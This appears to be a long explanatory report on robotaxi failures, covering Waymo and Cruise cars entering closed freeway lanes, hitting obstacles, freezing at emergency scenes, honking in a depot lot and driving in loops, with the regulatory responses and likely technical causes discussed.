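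In early November, three Waymos entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the permits for driverless cars, ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the department stressed that the Burlingame entries happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective measures. The department also cited a car that had tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280.

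The order applies to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). To return to California freeways, the company must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other conditions. Waymo pointed out that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, but it halted freeway trips elsewhere too. Before the pause, it offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

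A new recall followed on November 19. Waymo said that in unusual circumstances its cars may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy. (The other recall in the headline concerns junctions where police direct traffic by hand.) Rivers puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, apparently the entire fleet, and compares the temporary measure with the one for floods. In both cases, Waymo took the cars off the roads where they were failing.

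"Unusual circumstances" fairly describes any one entry, but not the whole series. Closed lanes are part of ordinary freeway driving, and they led the company to restrict its freeway service three times within eight months.

Human drivers also enter work zones, and they often hit something. In annual surveys by the Associated General Contractors of America, a trade association, more than half of highway contractors have reported at least one vehicle crashing into their work zones in the previous year. Waymo's cars hit no people or objects in the work-zone entries it reported. But the people who crash into work zones are often drunk, distracted or driving too fast for the layout. A sober, attentive driver might miss a badly placed sign and enter a closed ramp, as the cars did in Phoenix. Seven such drivers seem less likely to steer between cones into active roadworks in the same region on the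 same day.

### Collisions with things in plain view

Robotaxis have also hit clearly visible objects that their sensors had detected. In two of these cases, which the company explained in some detail, the software had wrongly predicted how a vehicle would move.

On March 23, 2023, an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible middle, pulled out from a stop in San Francisco and then halted in traffic. A Cruise car behind it braked too late and hit its rear at about 10 miles an hour. No one was injured. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, explained the cause when the company recalled the software in 300 cars.

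At first, the Cruise car detected both sections of the bus, and its software correctly identified it as a vehicle that could bend. As the bus pulled out, the rear section blocked the car's view of the front. The software kept predicting where the hidden front section would go and predicted that the rear would follow it. The car therefore responded to the front section's predicted movement instead of the actual movement of the rear section directly ahead. It did not brake hard enough until it was too close to stop in time.

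Simpler software would probably have done better. A system that treated the back of the bus as a plain box would have measured the box slowing down and braked. Human drivers also rear-end buses, usually because they are looking elsewhere or following too closely, but a driver watching the back of the bus would be very unlikely to hit it because of a belief about the front. Cruise updated its cars within two days and said it had found no other collision of this kind.

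The other case took place in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. A tow truck was pulling a backward-facing pickup at an angle, so the pickup stretched across a center turn lane and part of a traffic lane. A Waymo hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Both collisions caused minor damage and no injuries.

When Waymo recalled 444 vehicles in February 2024, it said the pickup and the tow truck had pointed in persistently different directions, which led the software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. The rest is inference. A vehicle normally moves the way its wheels point, so software that applied this pattern to the pickup would have predicted that it would move out of the Waymo's way. The planning software could then have chosen a path through the space the pickup was predicted to leave. But the pickup went where the tow truck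 pulled it, so that space did not clear.

People know that a towed vehicle follows the tow truck, whichever way it faces. The situation would still have been somewhat unusual for a human driver. Waymo described the towing as improper, and a pickup hanging into the next lane might catch a careless driver. The second collision is odder. If two human drivers had hit the same pickup within minutes, people would have blamed the tow truck. Because both cars were Waymos, their shared software is at least as good an explanation, which makes this a clear example of a correlated failure, even with only two cars.

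Chains and gates caused more collisions than wet concrete or flood water, and those collisions are less well explained. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, citing seven cases since December 2022 in which Waymos had hit chains or gates. Waymo then told the regulator about nine more, the last on December 11, 2024. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers 1,212 vehicles, states that none of the 16 collisions injured anyone.

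The stated defect has two possible parts, how the system detected the barrier and how it responded to the detection, which together cover nearly everything the software does. The cause is listed as "NR" (not reported), so it is unclear how many of the cars failed to detect a chain and how many detected one but still drove into it.

A robotaxi may miss a chain across a driveway because the chain is thin and sags in the middle, so only a few lidar points may land on it while many more land on the pavement beyond. Software that looks for solid objects could treat those few points as noise. A gate is easier to detect but harder to predict, because one that is open when the car approaches may close before the car gets through. People hit chains too, especially in poor light, which is why owners hang flags or reflectors on them. A driver should be able to see a closed gate in daylight.

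Waymo says it had already identified these barriers as a weakness and was working on updates when the investigation began. It released the main update on November 7, 2024, and had installed it across the fleet by December 26. The last reported collision happened between those dates, so it is unclear whether the car involved had the new software. Waymo claims only that the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions. It filed the recall in May 2025, more than four months after the last car had received the update, and said it did so to meet its reporting obligations.

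## Freezing near emergency scenes

At a fire, a robotaxi may encounter hoses on the pavement, an engine parked across two lanes, people walking in the road and an officer waving traffic away, all within a few seconds. In San Francisco in 2023, some robotaxis stopped at such scenes for minutes, while others drove straight into them.

By early August 2023, the city's firefighters had filed about 55 reports of these encounters, most of them since May, according to Mission Local (2023). They titled the reports "Unusual Occurrence" until June, when the department switched to "Autonomous Vehicle Incident".

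### What the firefighters recorded

Cyrus Farivar, a reporter at Forbes, obtained the department's memos through a public records request and published them. They cover at least 68 occasions on which a robotaxi interfered with emergency crews or otherwise worried them, according to a newsletter article, Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?*

Several cars blocked narrow streets, so fire trucks on their way to a fire had to take another route. Others got stuck where crews were already working, and firefighters had to position hoses and ladders around them. A few parked in front of fire stations and trapped the trucks inside.

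Cars that kept moving also caused trouble, and a couple of Cruise cars drove over fire hoses. The Hustle's *Where there's smoke, there's an autonomous vehicle blocking a fire* lists one car that ran through emergency tape into downed electrical wires and another that entered an active fire scene and parked on a hose. On January 21, 2023, a fire crew smashed a Cruise car's window to stop it. The Drive reports that Cruise cars had also tried to drive over hoses in April and June 2022. A tire resting on a hose can restrict the flow of water, which may be the only supply for a crew inside a burning building.

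The memos are firsthand, so they are good evidence of how the cars went wrong. They are a poor basis for estimating how often it happened, because nobody files a report when a robotaxi pulls over properly. Some entries are also fairly innocuous, such as one about a car that drove through a scene without hindering anyone. The companies could provide those figures, but according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), neither disclosed how often its cars had impeded emergency crews.

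The causes are mostly unknown. Neither company gave a reason, according to The Hustle, which cites NPR. The closest thing to an explanation is Cruise's remark, quoted by Fortune (2023), that its cars sometimes "enter a fail state" and pause, but Cruise was describing sudden stops in general, not stops at emergency scenes. Fire officials told Mission Local that the companies' representatives were good to work with, though one official said "they do not have a good product."

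### The ambulance on August 14, 2023

The most serious accusation in the memos concerns the death of a pedestrian, Sammy Davis. A city bus with a human driver struck Davis on August 14, 2023, and doctors declared him dead 20 to 30 minutes after he reached the hospital. In its report, the fire department blamed two stalled Cruise cars for delaying the ambulance and said the delay "contributed" to a "poor outcome", according to Popular Science's *Self-driving taxis blocked an ambulance and the patient died*. Four days before the collision, state regulators had voted to let Cruise run its paid service around the clock.

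Cruise denied that its cars had blocked the ambulance and showed its video to Understanding AI. In Understanding AI's account, a fire truck had closed the left lanes of a one-way street to protect the crash site, and three Cruise cars were caught in the traffic behind it. One soon left. The ambulance then pulled up behind one of the remaining two. The front car drove off before the paramedics had loaded Davis. The rear car was still there about a minute after they had loaded him, and the fire truck eventually backed up so that the ambulance could pass on the left. The rear car stood still for more than six minutes in all.

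The memo wrongly put the stalled cars in two lanes. The video shows them one behind the other in the same lane, with other cars squeezing past on the right the whole time. Cruise argued that the ambulance could have passed there too, but that doesn't follow, because an ambulance is wider than a car. Understanding AI thought the lane might have been too narrow.

Two emergency physicians told Understanding AI that a one-minute delay probably made no difference to someone as badly hurt as Davis. The department later said that its chief had not attributed the death to Cruise's cars. The evidence therefore suggests that the cars did not cause Davis's death, though nobody can rule out that they did. If the physicians are right, the stoppage was low-stakes only because Davis was so badly hurt, and the same delay might have mattered to another patient.

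Both physicians also said human drivers commonly get in the way of ambulances. One of them, Colleen Smith, described frequent delays in New York because ambulances have to get around human-driven cars. Still, a driver with an ambulance behind them would be unlikely to sit still for six minutes, and if they did, a paramedic could bang on the window and tell them to move.

### The freezing robot problem

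Robots were freezing in crowds before any driverless taxi carried a passenger. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). When a crowd is dense enough, a robot's planning software rates every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stands still or makes pointless detours, even though a person could walk through.

A robotaxi can freeze if its software predicts each person's movements separately, as if nobody reacted to anybody else. The software can predict fairly well where someone will be in half a second. In five seconds, that person could have gone in any of several directions, so the software has to allow for a larger area. A safe path must avoid everyone's area for as long as the car is passing. With enough people nearby, or a long enough forecast, the areas merge and no safe path remains.

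An invented example shows how quickly this happens. Two firefighters stand 6 meters apart, and a car 2.1 meters wide wants to drive between them. The software keeps a margin beside each firefighter that grows by 1 meter for every second it looks ahead. The free width *t* seconds ahead is therefore 6 − 2*t* meters, which is too narrow for the car beyond 1.95 seconds.

Driving more slowly makes the problem worse. Suppose a 5-meter-long car has its front bumper 5 meters short of the firefighters. It has to travel 10 meters before its rear is clear of them. To do that within 1.95 seconds, it would have to average more than 11 miles an hour, which is too fast for driving between two firefighters. At a walking pace of 1.5 meters a second, it would need almost seven seconds, but the forecast gap closes completely after three.

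Waiting doesn't help either. A second later, the firefighters may still be standing 6 meters apart, but the software again forecasts that the gap between them will close in two seconds. The car could stay stopped for as long as they stand there.

Predicting each person more accurately would help in the example, because the margins would grow more slowly, but Trautman and Krause argued that it isn't enough in general. In a dense crowd, people walk so close together that even a perfect forecast of each person's path may leave no opening as wide as the robot. People get through such crowds because others shift a little to let them pass, and a forecast that treats everyone separately leaves this out.

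They propose predicting everyone's movements together, including the robot's own. The software still starts with a range of likely paths for each person, but then gives a low probability to any combination that brings two people, or a person and the robot, too close together. In most of the likely combinations that remain, a person and the robot each move over slightly. The robot follows its part of the best combination. In the example, the software might predict that the firefighters will keep out of the way of a slowly approaching car, so that neither margin grows beyond 1 meter. The free width then stays at 4 meters, and the car can creep through with 95 centimeters to spare on each side, in addition to the margins.

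This works only if people make room. At a fire they may be unable to, and they shouldn't have to. San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said firefighters "cannot be paying attention to an autonomous vehicle" when they have ladders to put up. A car that relied on people moving aside could push into those who had their backs to it. The remedy seems better suited to a crowd outside a bar than to a fire crew.

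No company has confirmed the freezing robot problem as the cause of any of these stoppages. It would explain why a car stays put for minutes among people who are barely moving, but so would a slow answer from remote assistance or a fault state that lasts until someone clears it. Joint prediction is at least possible in Waymo's newer software, where one component handles both other road users' movements and the car's own paths. The companies could tell from their logs whether the software had failed to find a path or had found one and was waiting for permission. Without the logs, a video might offer a clue, because a car with the freezing robot problem should drive off as soon as the people around it step away, while a car in a fault state should stay stopped.

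### Austin in March 2026

The best-known case of this kind occurred after Cruise's cars were gone. Early on March 1, 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 others at a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin, Texas. The first emergency call came at 1:58 a.m. Roger Patterson, a commander in the county's ambulance service, told a city hearing that a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street about eight minutes later and blocked an ambulance, The Austin Chronicle reported. The ambulance took another route.

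Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the car was on its way to pick up a passenger and blocked the street for about a minute while the ambulance tried to pass. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting* reports that a video showed the car stopped sideways in the road. It may have begun to turn around. A police officer got in and drove it into a parking garage within a minute and a half of reaching the scene, according to The Texas Tribune.

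What happened some minutes after the widely shared video may have been worse. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances between Sixth and Seventh streets, and they reported four or five Waymos stacked up at Sixth and Guadalupe with ambulances backing up behind them. Firefighters and police tried to direct the cars with hand signals. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*, a Waymo also froze because of all the pedestrians nearby. Of the published cases, this one sounds most like the freezing robot problem, though the explanation came from people at the scene, not the car's logs.

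The ambulance service said the incident had no significant effect on patient care. Waymo told the Tribune that it appreciated first responders and was committed to "continuous learning", but it did not give a cause. The company also told council members that it would not attend the hearing on April 29, and Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026) confirms that it did not attend.

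The events in Austin also test changes that San Francisco's firefighters requested in 2023. Darius Luttropp, the department's deputy chief of operations, told Understanding AI that they wanted to be able to take manual control of a stalled car and talk to the company's remote staff without leaning through the window. They also wanted the companies to receive automatic warnings about places to avoid. Waymo said at the time that its cars already allowed manual control and that it was experimenting with alerts audible outside the car. It had a warning system in Phoenix and was working on one for San Francisco. Cruise was further behind. Its guide encouraged crews to call a toll-free number, but the fire department didn't issue them cell phones.

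Manual control clearly helped in Austin. Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs a Texas nonprofit that campaigns for safer transportation, pointed out that police had no such option four years earlier. But using it took up an officer's time during a mass shooting. TechCrunch found at least six emergencies through March 2026 in which first responders had to take control of a Waymo, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*. In June, an officer moved another Waymo that was blocking the road to a gas explosion at an apartment building. Waymo has its own roadside workers, but someone already at the scene will nearly always get to the car first.

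When Austin officials expect many emergency vehicles at an incident, they also email the robotaxi companies and ask them to keep their cars at least 1,000 feet away for an hour or more. Waymo said it has since changed its rules for major events to match or exceed that request. This should keep later cars away, but it probably would not have helped the first car, which reached Nueces Street only eight minutes after the first call, when dispatchers had more urgent work.

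### NHTSA's letter

In a letter to developers of driverless cars dated July 8, 2026, the federal regulator described a pattern of cars driving directly into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, called this a "functional insufficiency", a safety engineering term for when a system falls short even though no part of it has broken.

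Morrison also rejected a common defense, writing that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" He is right at least about big cities. San Francisco's busiest fire engine alone answers about 9,100 calls a year, or 25 a day, so a fleet that drives there day and night will meet emergency crews often, even though any one scene may have an unusual layout.

The letter did not name any company or set penalties, but it announced meetings by the end of the month where developers were to present their solutions. It gave no test that a car would have to pass, so it's hard to tell when a company has done enough. NHTSA has started work on performance standards for automated vehicles, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, and these standards could eventually provide such a test.

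### Gestures, flares and parked engines

Most of what a robotaxi relies on elsewhere, such as lane markings, traffic lights and the stored map, may not apply at an emergency scene. A flare on the asphalt can close a lane, and an officer's raised hand overrides a green light. A fire engine parked at an angle across two lanes may be shielding the people behind it, so the car should not look for a way around it as it might with a double-parked delivery van, even if both leave the same amount of free road.

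To obey a hand signal, a robotaxi's software has to detect the person giving it, determine whether they have the authority to direct traffic, recognize the gesture, and work out which vehicle it is meant for. The software then has to keep following the instruction until a new one replaces it. If the car fails to obey, a bystander may not be able to tell which step went wrong.

Waymo's recall of November 19, 2026, concerned junctions where police direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal, it followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers describes cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Together, the two accounts suggest that the officer told the car to wait, something came between them, and the car moved off. This is an inference, but it fits software that replaces its plan many times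 a second. If the officer drops out of the data and the software doesn't store the instruction, the next plan may go back to following the traffic light.

A human driver whose view of the officer is blocked by a passing truck still knows to wait. Waymo's software seems to have stopped accounting for the officer too soon after losing sight of them, which is nearly the reverse of the fault in the articulated bus collision, where Cruise's software relied too heavily on its prediction about something hidden.

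Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company called this recall and the one over closed freeway lanes "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". Waymo also said its data confirmed that the cars were making roads safer by reducing the kinds of crashes that human impairment, distraction and error cause. That may well be true, but a reduction in crashes doesn't show how well the cars follow a police officer's instructions.

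On the day Waymo finished that update, one of its cars tried to pass a police traffic break on Highway 280 in San Francisco, according to video described in the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a traffic break, police cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all lanes to hold back traffic, usually so crews can clear debris or a crash ahead. The Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way there, according to Rivers.

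The cause is not public. The Associated Press quotes Waymo on the construction zones its cars had entered, but not on the traffic break. The software may have detected the police cars but treated them as slow vehicles to overtake. A single patrol car weaving across four lanes leaves three of them empty at any moment, so software that looks for a free lane will keep finding one, even though the maneuver is meant to close the whole road.

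In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes being confused by traffic breaks after moving to California. Hogan slowed down and stayed behind the police anyway, reasoning that an officer swerving with the lights on probably doesn't want to be passed. Traffic breaks would therefore confuse some competent drivers too, but few of them would try to pass on the shoulder.

Hogan argues more broadly that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of rules, and that the social side was always going to be the hard part for robotaxis. He also asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. Any fix has to address that question. The activists in San Francisco needed a cone to stop a robotaxi, but if the cars obeyed anyone who waved, a stranger could stop one or send it through a red light just by gesturing. A human driver looks at the uniform,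 the patrol car and the crash behind the officer, and usually judges correctly without formal proof.

### Why some cars freeze and others drive in

The same way of choosing what to do could lead a robotaxi to make both a seemingly timid error, stopping in front of an ambulance, and a seemingly bold one, driving over a fire hose. As far as outsiders can tell, the software mostly looks for a safe path along its route. At the edge of a fire scene it may well find one, because the hose lies low, the tape is thin and the lane beside the engine is clear. Further in, people and equipment may block every path, and the car then stops by default.

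The car that entered an active fire scene and then parked on a hose may have gone through both stages in one incident. A human driver would usually have taken another street earlier. Someone who sees smoke and flashing lights two blocks ahead knows they'll be in the way there, without having to work out whether the car would fit between the firefighters.

The slower component of Waymo's software, which interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle, is meant to provide this kind of judgment. Waymo had described it before the stoppages in Austin, but it is not known whether the cars there were running it or whether it recognized the emergency.

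The two kinds of failure may also have less in common than this suggests, and they might need separate repairs. A car that never detected the flashing lights needs better perception, while one that detected everything and still couldn't find a way out needs to be better at leaving, perhaps by reversing or by letting someone at the scene direct it. NHTSA's letter put both under one heading, which makes sense for a regulator concerned with the results.

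Those repairs could work against each other. If Waymo made its cars more reluctant to enter a scene, more of them might stop at its edge, where the next fire engine has to get through, while making them more willing to creep forward among people might put more of them on hoses. Keeping cars away altogether avoids this trade-off, but only for cars that haven't arrived yet. A car already there has to recognize from lights, smoke and gestures that it should leave, and then find a way out that doesn't block anyone else.

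## Honking all night and driving in circles

In August 2024, Waymo's cars honked at each other at four in the morning in the company's own parking lot, which should be about the easiest place to drive. The honking lasted up to an hour at a time. Other Waymos have driven in circles or driven one after another down the same dead-end street. In most of these cases, any single action was reasonable or at least harmless. Repeating it caused the trouble, and nothing in the software stopped the repetition in time.

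### The lot at Second and Harrison

On July 28, 2024, Waymo began using a rented lot beside two apartment buildings in San Francisco, where its cars could wait between trips. Sophia Tung, a software engineer who lived on the 13th floor of one of the buildings, soon began streaming webcam video of the lot, set to relaxing music. She told The Verge that the lot usually filled up at around 4 a.m., and then the honking began (*A nightly Waymo robotaxi parking lot honkfest is waking San Francisco neighbors*). Another neighbor, Russell Pofsky, heard a honk "like every four seconds", according to a news report excerpted by World Culture Pictorial.

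Waymo first said that its cars "may briefly honk" in its lots. Randol White, who lived next door, disputed the word "briefly" in the Los Angeles Times article *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking*. White had welcomed the cars as a change from rowdy baseball crowds, but found nobody in the lot to complain to. Residents told NBC Bay Area that the company responded only after the livestreams and the news coverage (*San Francisco residents speak out as Waymo works to stop honking issues*).

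Waymo, unusually, has stated the cause. Its cars honk "if other cars get too close while reversing toward us", according to a company statement quoted by Hope (2024) in *Waymo Self-Driving Taxis Get Software Update, Silences Honking*. Vishay Nihalani, Waymo's director of product and operations, later explained that the company wanted to prevent even collisions that would not be its car's fault, according to Pena (2024) in *Waymo exec. joins livestream, apologizes to SF residents for robotaxi honking mess*. The typical case is a driver who backs out of a parking space without seeing the car behind.

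Waymo said the feature had been "working great in the city", and there is no obvious reason to doubt it. Newser's *Waymo Says It's Stopped the Overnight Honking* (2024) dates the feature to January, about half a year before these complaints. On a street, a driver reversing toward a Waymo usually hears the honk and brakes, so the car has no reason to keep honking. Such encounters are also fairly rare.

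Neither of these things was true in the lot. Cars there back in and out of spaces all the time, and the reversing car was usually another Waymo, whose sensors already covered the space behind it. According to NBC Bay Area, Waymo explained that the cars did not identify their neighbors as Waymos, so they honked as they would at a human driver. It isn't public whether a Waymo's software reacts to horns. If it doesn't, honking at another Waymo could not prevent further honking.

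Crowding made the honking much worse. Among *n* moving cars there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so going from 5 cars to 20 raises the number of pairs from 10 to 190. A car honks only when another is close and reversing toward it. Suppose this is true of one pair in 50 at any moment. A lot with 5 moving cars would average 0.2 such pairs and be quiet most of the time, while a lot with 20 would average 3.8 and nearly always have a car honking.

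The one-in-50 figure is invented, and it would be lower in a larger lot, but the pattern matches what the neighbors heard. Christopher Cherry, quoted by Digital Trends, described "a couple of honks here and there" that got worse as more cars arrived. The pattern may also explain why Waymo did not foresee the problem. A trial with two or three cars in a lot would have produced an occasional honk, which nobody would have thought worth fixing.

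### Each fix and what it uncovered

Waymo announced a software update on Tuesday, August 13, that it said should make the cars quieter. That night several of them missed the lot, drove into a cul-de-sac next to Tung's building, got backed up and honked. According to Newser, Waymo said the update had stopped the honking in the lot but had led to the jam on the street. Waymo did not explain how a change to the horn could send cars down the wrong street. The update may have changed more than the horn.

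Waymo made a second fix on Wednesday. Tung told The Verge that the company had "disabled the cul de sac completely" and treated the neighbors to ice cream (*Waymo’s robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake*). A couple of quiet days followed.

Then, at the weekend, so many cars came back at once that a line formed outside the entrance. One car reversed toward the car behind it, which honked and backed up, causing the next car to do the same, and so on down the line. TechCrunch's *The Waymo robotaxi honking problem has been resolved (for real this time)* reports that the honking resumed at 4 a.m. on Saturday. Tung heard no honking on Sunday night. On Monday, Nihalani appeared on Tung's livestream to apologize, and Waymo issued another patch.

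The chain reaction shows how two reasonable rules can combine badly. Honking at a car that reverses toward you makes sense, and so does backing away if there is room. But in a line of ten cars, one car backing up at the front could set off nine honks and leave every car farther from the entrance.

The first fix probably failed at the entrance because Waymo had tied it to a place. The Verge inferred that the restrictions inside the lot didn't apply to cars waiting on the road. If so, the cars still followed the original honking rule just outside the gate, even though honking was no more useful there. NBC Bay Area reported that later patches stopped the honking "in and around" the lot, which sounds as if Waymo expanded the area but still tied the fix to location.

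Letting the cars recognize each other could prevent the same trouble at any depot, and Pena reports that Waymo would love to have such a feature. Keeping the cars from lining up would also help. Waymo (2025) describes sending cars back to its depots in waves during the December 2025 blackout in San Francisco, when cars blocking one another had become a much bigger problem.

Silencing the horns also would not by itself have stopped the cars from backing toward one another. The published accounts of the patch mention only honking, so it is unclear whether the cars outside the entrance stopped doing this. The noise was a nuisance, but it was also how the neighbors, and through them the company, learned that something was going wrong.

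### Was the honking an error?

Each time, a car detected another car reversing toward it, measured the gap and sounded the horn, as its designers intended. An engineer who examined any one of these honks would have found nothing to repair.

People who called the honking a failure were mostly judging its result. OECD's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Cause Noise Disturbance in San Francisco* (2024), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, counts the honking as an incident because the design and use of the feature directly led to the disturbance. The entry is AI-generated and doesn't represent the organization's official view. Its reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but a disturbance doesn't prove that the system made an error, since a fire alarm that works correctly would also wake the neighbors.

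A better reason to call the honking an error is that in the lot the rule did not serve its purpose, which was to warn a driver who had not seen the Waymo. Software can't easily detect whether a driver has seen the car, so the rule triggered a honk when another car reversed close to it. On a street, a driver doing that usually hasn't seen the Waymo, but in the lot this was almost never the case, and silence would have been better, with no downside. Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore* reports that Nihalani made much the same distinction, saying that Waymo meant the cars to honk on public roads and never in the lot. The error was in the design of the rule rather than in any car's application of it.

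People honk uselessly too, but a parking attendant who honked at a colleague every four seconds would probably stop within a minute or two, perhaps because the colleague told them to or someone shouted from a window. White also complained, and described it as "yelling into the void".

### Eight circles in Scottsdale

On Monday, December 9, 2024, Mike Johns, an artificial intelligence consultant from Los Angeles, took a Waymo from Scottsdale, Arizona, to the Phoenix airport. Near the pickup point, the car began driving in circles around a parking lot. Johns counted eight circles and estimated that the episode lasted five to seven minutes, according to Lake (2025), in *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control*. Waymo said the delay was just over five minutes.

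Johns at first wrote that he had missed his flight, and some reports repeated this. He actually caught it, as the Los Angeles Times noted in a correction to *Los Angeles man is trapped in circling Waymo on way to airport* (2025).

Johns didn't have to call for help, because a Waymo employee called the car and said a notification had come in about a possible "routing issue", as Bacon recounts in *Waymo passenger nearly misses his flight after car drives in circles*. So some part of Waymo's system had detected a problem with the trip, while the software driving the car carried on as before. The trigger for the notification is not public. It could have been a check for repeated laps, or simply for a late car.

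Waymo called this a "looping event" and said it had addressed it in a regularly scheduled software update, but gave no cause. Ars Technica's *I'm getting dizzy* reports that the company also didn't answer when asked whether the update fixed the routing at that one location or a general problem that could have affected riders elsewhere. The difference matters, as the honking lot shows, because a fix for one parking lot would leave the same problem in others until another passenger ran into it.

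Two days after Johns's ride, someone posted a video of an empty Waymo repeatedly circling a roundabout, with the text "Sorry I'm late, my WAYMO did 37 laps in the roundabout." Jalopnik's *Empty Waymo Robotaxi Loops Roundabout 37 Times* accepts the figure, but Newser's *Empty Waymo Robotaxi Can't Escape a Roundabout* (2024) notes that the video lasts only a few seconds. The post reads like a joke, and the figure is at best one person's count.

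Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pass Emergency Vehicle Review* quotes a TechCrunch report in which Waymo said that the car had no passengers and that a fleet-wide update had addressed the issue. Futurism notes that the company did not share the cause. It is also unclear how the car got out. Although Waymo has not connected the two incidents, the same fault may have caused both, since they came to light in the same month and ABC30's *Man's ride to airport takes turn after Waymo gets stuck* (2025) describes Johns's car as circling a roundabout in a parking lot.

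### How a car could circle forever

Waymo has not explained the behavior, so the following mechanism is only an illustration of how a sensible plan can repeat endlessly. There is no evidence that Waymo's software works this way.

In a hypothetical example, a robotaxi is leaving a parking lot with two exits. Its planning software chooses the nearer one, but a closed gate blocks the way. The software records the blockage and sends the car around the lot to find another way out. A lap takes 38 seconds, but the software deletes the record after 20, so it can send the car back to the same gate.

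The record disappears when the car is about halfway around. The nearer exit counts as open again and is still the shortest way out, so the software sends the car back there. The car finds the gate closed and starts another lap. Each decision is correct given the information the software has at that moment, but the car keeps circling until the gate opens or someone intervenes.

The car leaves only if the software keeps the record for longer than a lap takes. If it keeps the record for 60 seconds, the car passes the gate again 22 seconds before the record expires. The nearer exit still counts as blocked, so the software chooses the other one and the car leaves.

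Even with a longer memory, the car can get stuck in a loop. Suppose both exits are blocked and driving from one to the other takes 70 seconds. With a 60-second memory, the software deletes the record of the first blockage before the car reaches the second, so the car shuttles between the two. But keeping every record forever would soon make the software treat many open streets as closed, because most obstructions in a city are temporary, such as a van making a delivery.

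Counting repeated passes would be more robust. If a car passes the same spot in the same direction three times without getting closer to its destination, the software could park it and request help. This works even if nobody knows why the car is circling. The limit would have to allow for harmless repetition, such as when a taxi goes around the block because its passenger isn't ready.

The real case most like the illustration happened at a post office in Venice, California. A Waymo carrying Kevin Chen, a software engineer who films his rides, drove into the parking lot, where the exit gate was locked. According to Ettinger's *Waymo autonomous taxi gets trapped in a parking lot*, the car looped five times while a postal supervisor warned Chen that mail carriers were about to drive in. Remote staff tried and failed to get the car to leave through the entrance, and after eight minutes a Waymo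 worker arrived and drove it out. The failed attempt suggests that a short memory was not the whole problem. Perhaps the car's map showed the entrance as one-way.

In Scottsdale, nobody reported a blocked exit. The map might have shown an exit where there was only a curb, or one part of the software might have kept choosing a turn that another part kept rejecting. A full video from outside the car might help narrow down the cause, because a car that repeatedly detects a blocked exit should slow at the same point on every lap.

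### What the driver, the rider and the agent can do

Human drivers also often take another lap of a roundabout when they can't read the signs in time. With a passenger aboard, even the second lap is a little embarrassing, and by the third the passenger has probably said something. The driver then takes any exit and works out the route later.

Boredom and embarrassment are useful here because repetition alone can trigger them, even when a driver doesn't know why the plan keeps failing. Driving software has no such reaction unless engineers build in a substitute, such as the lap counter.

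Johns could have stopped the car with the "Pull over" button, which is in Waymo's app and on the passenger screen and tells the car to find a safe place to stop. His spokesperson told Ars Technica that he "was not immediately aware" of the button. The Autopian doubts that Johns was ever really trapped, since the button would have done what he wanted and the remote operator stops the car at the end of his video.

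The button for stopping the car might have helped, but it relies on the same software that was driving in circles, and nobody has shown how well it works in the middle of a loop. A rider who is dizzy and late for a flight is also unlikely to look for a feature he has never used. Johns told ABC30 that he had wondered whether, by the tenth loop, he would need to jump into the driver's seat, which could have been more dangerous than the circling.

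The agent told Johns that she couldn't control the car, asked him to use his app, and said she was trying to pull it over. The car's screens displayed "finding a spot". Waymo later said that its agent "did help initiate maneuvers that helped resolve the issue". Both accounts can be true, because Waymo's staff can advise a car without steering it. Johns suspected he was talking to a bot, which Waymo denied.

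The car on the roundabout had no passenger to report the problem. Jalopnik suggests that a remote worker could have freed it by setting a waypoint elsewhere, which sounds right, but someone first had to find out that it was circling.

### Fifty cars, one dead end

In the fall of 2021, Waymos kept driving up a dead-end block of 15th Avenue in San Francisco, turning around and leaving. In CBS News' *Self-driving cars keep turning down a dead-end San Francisco street*, one resident said up to 50 came on some days, "literally every five minutes". Fifty cars a day is an average of one every 29 minutes, so "every five minutes" must describe busy periods.

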